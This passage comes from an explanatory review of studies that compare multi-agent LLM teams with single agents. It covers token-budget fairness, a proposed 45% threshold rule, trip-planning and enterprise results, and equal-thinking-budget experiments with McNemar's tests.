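It's also unclear how equal the token budgets were. The study reports matching all designs at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but it also reports that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget. Its figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that hybrid teams used nearly five times as many tokens as the single agent. If the teams did use more, the *Plancraft* result is stronger because they lost despite the advantage, but extra computing could explain part of their gain on the finance task.

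Kim and colleagues also propose a general rule, which they call their most robust finding, that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of tasks. But the effect behind the rule, that adding agents helps less when a single agent is already strong, does not pass their strictest test, which accounts for there being only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The effect that does pass is that systems tend to score higher where a single agent scores higher. The rule fit 15 of 16 further comparisons on coding and terminal tasks, but each used only 20 tasks, and the researchers call individual comparisons of that size underpowered.

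Other studies of practical tasks also suggest that the number of agents matters less than what they do:

- *Agentic AI for Trip Planning Optimization Application* (2026) reports 77.4% for its own team of agents, 30.4% for a single agent and 23.6% for a generic team. The generic team did worst, so having several agents can't by itself explain the gain. The researchers also generated the test set, which makes an independent test desirable.
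- *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner and an executor. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair scored 6.8 points higher on one kind of business software, where tasks often involve linked records, and slightly lower on another. With the stronger Opus 4.6, the overall difference almost disappeared.

Bui and colleagues compared their team of travel-planning agents with a sequential planner under unusually similar conditions. Both systems used the same models, training method, 45 training requests and total number of tool calls, and the researchers averaged results over four runs. They took the results for well-known commercial models from other papers, so those comparisons are much less controlled.

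#### Equal thinking budgets

The experiment that most tightly controlled the amount of reasoning used questions that require linking several facts, not planning tasks. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same maximum number of thinking tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the teams between 33.3% and 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent led the best team by only 0.3 points.

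In one published comparison on 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 only as a team working in sequence. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0003 for this difference. Neither setup had to use its full token limit. The single agent recorded about 262 thinking tokens per question and the team 530, so the single agent apparently answered more questions correctly with half as many thinking tokens.

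Tran and Kiela argue on theoretical grounds that messages agents write from the full context can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. A single agent that used its context perfectly would therefore do at least as well as a team. Real models don't use context perfectly, and when they replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, the team did better than the single agent.

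A team of agents can also be equivalent to a single agent. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) shows that if every agent in a team uses the same model, one model can play all the roles in turn. Given the same instructions, context and settings at each step, it produces the same conversations with the same probabilities, often with less computation because it doesn't have to reprocess shared text. In such cases, any advantage of the team comes from the sequence of prompts, which a single agent can also use.

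A fair control gives the single agent the same opportunities as the team. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) compares trained teams with a single trained agent that answers three times and takes the most common answer. This gives the agent as many samples as the paper's voting team. The paper uses McNemar's test to compare results on the same problems. It also reports the tokens each system used, since three answers from one agent can use fewer tokens than three from a team.
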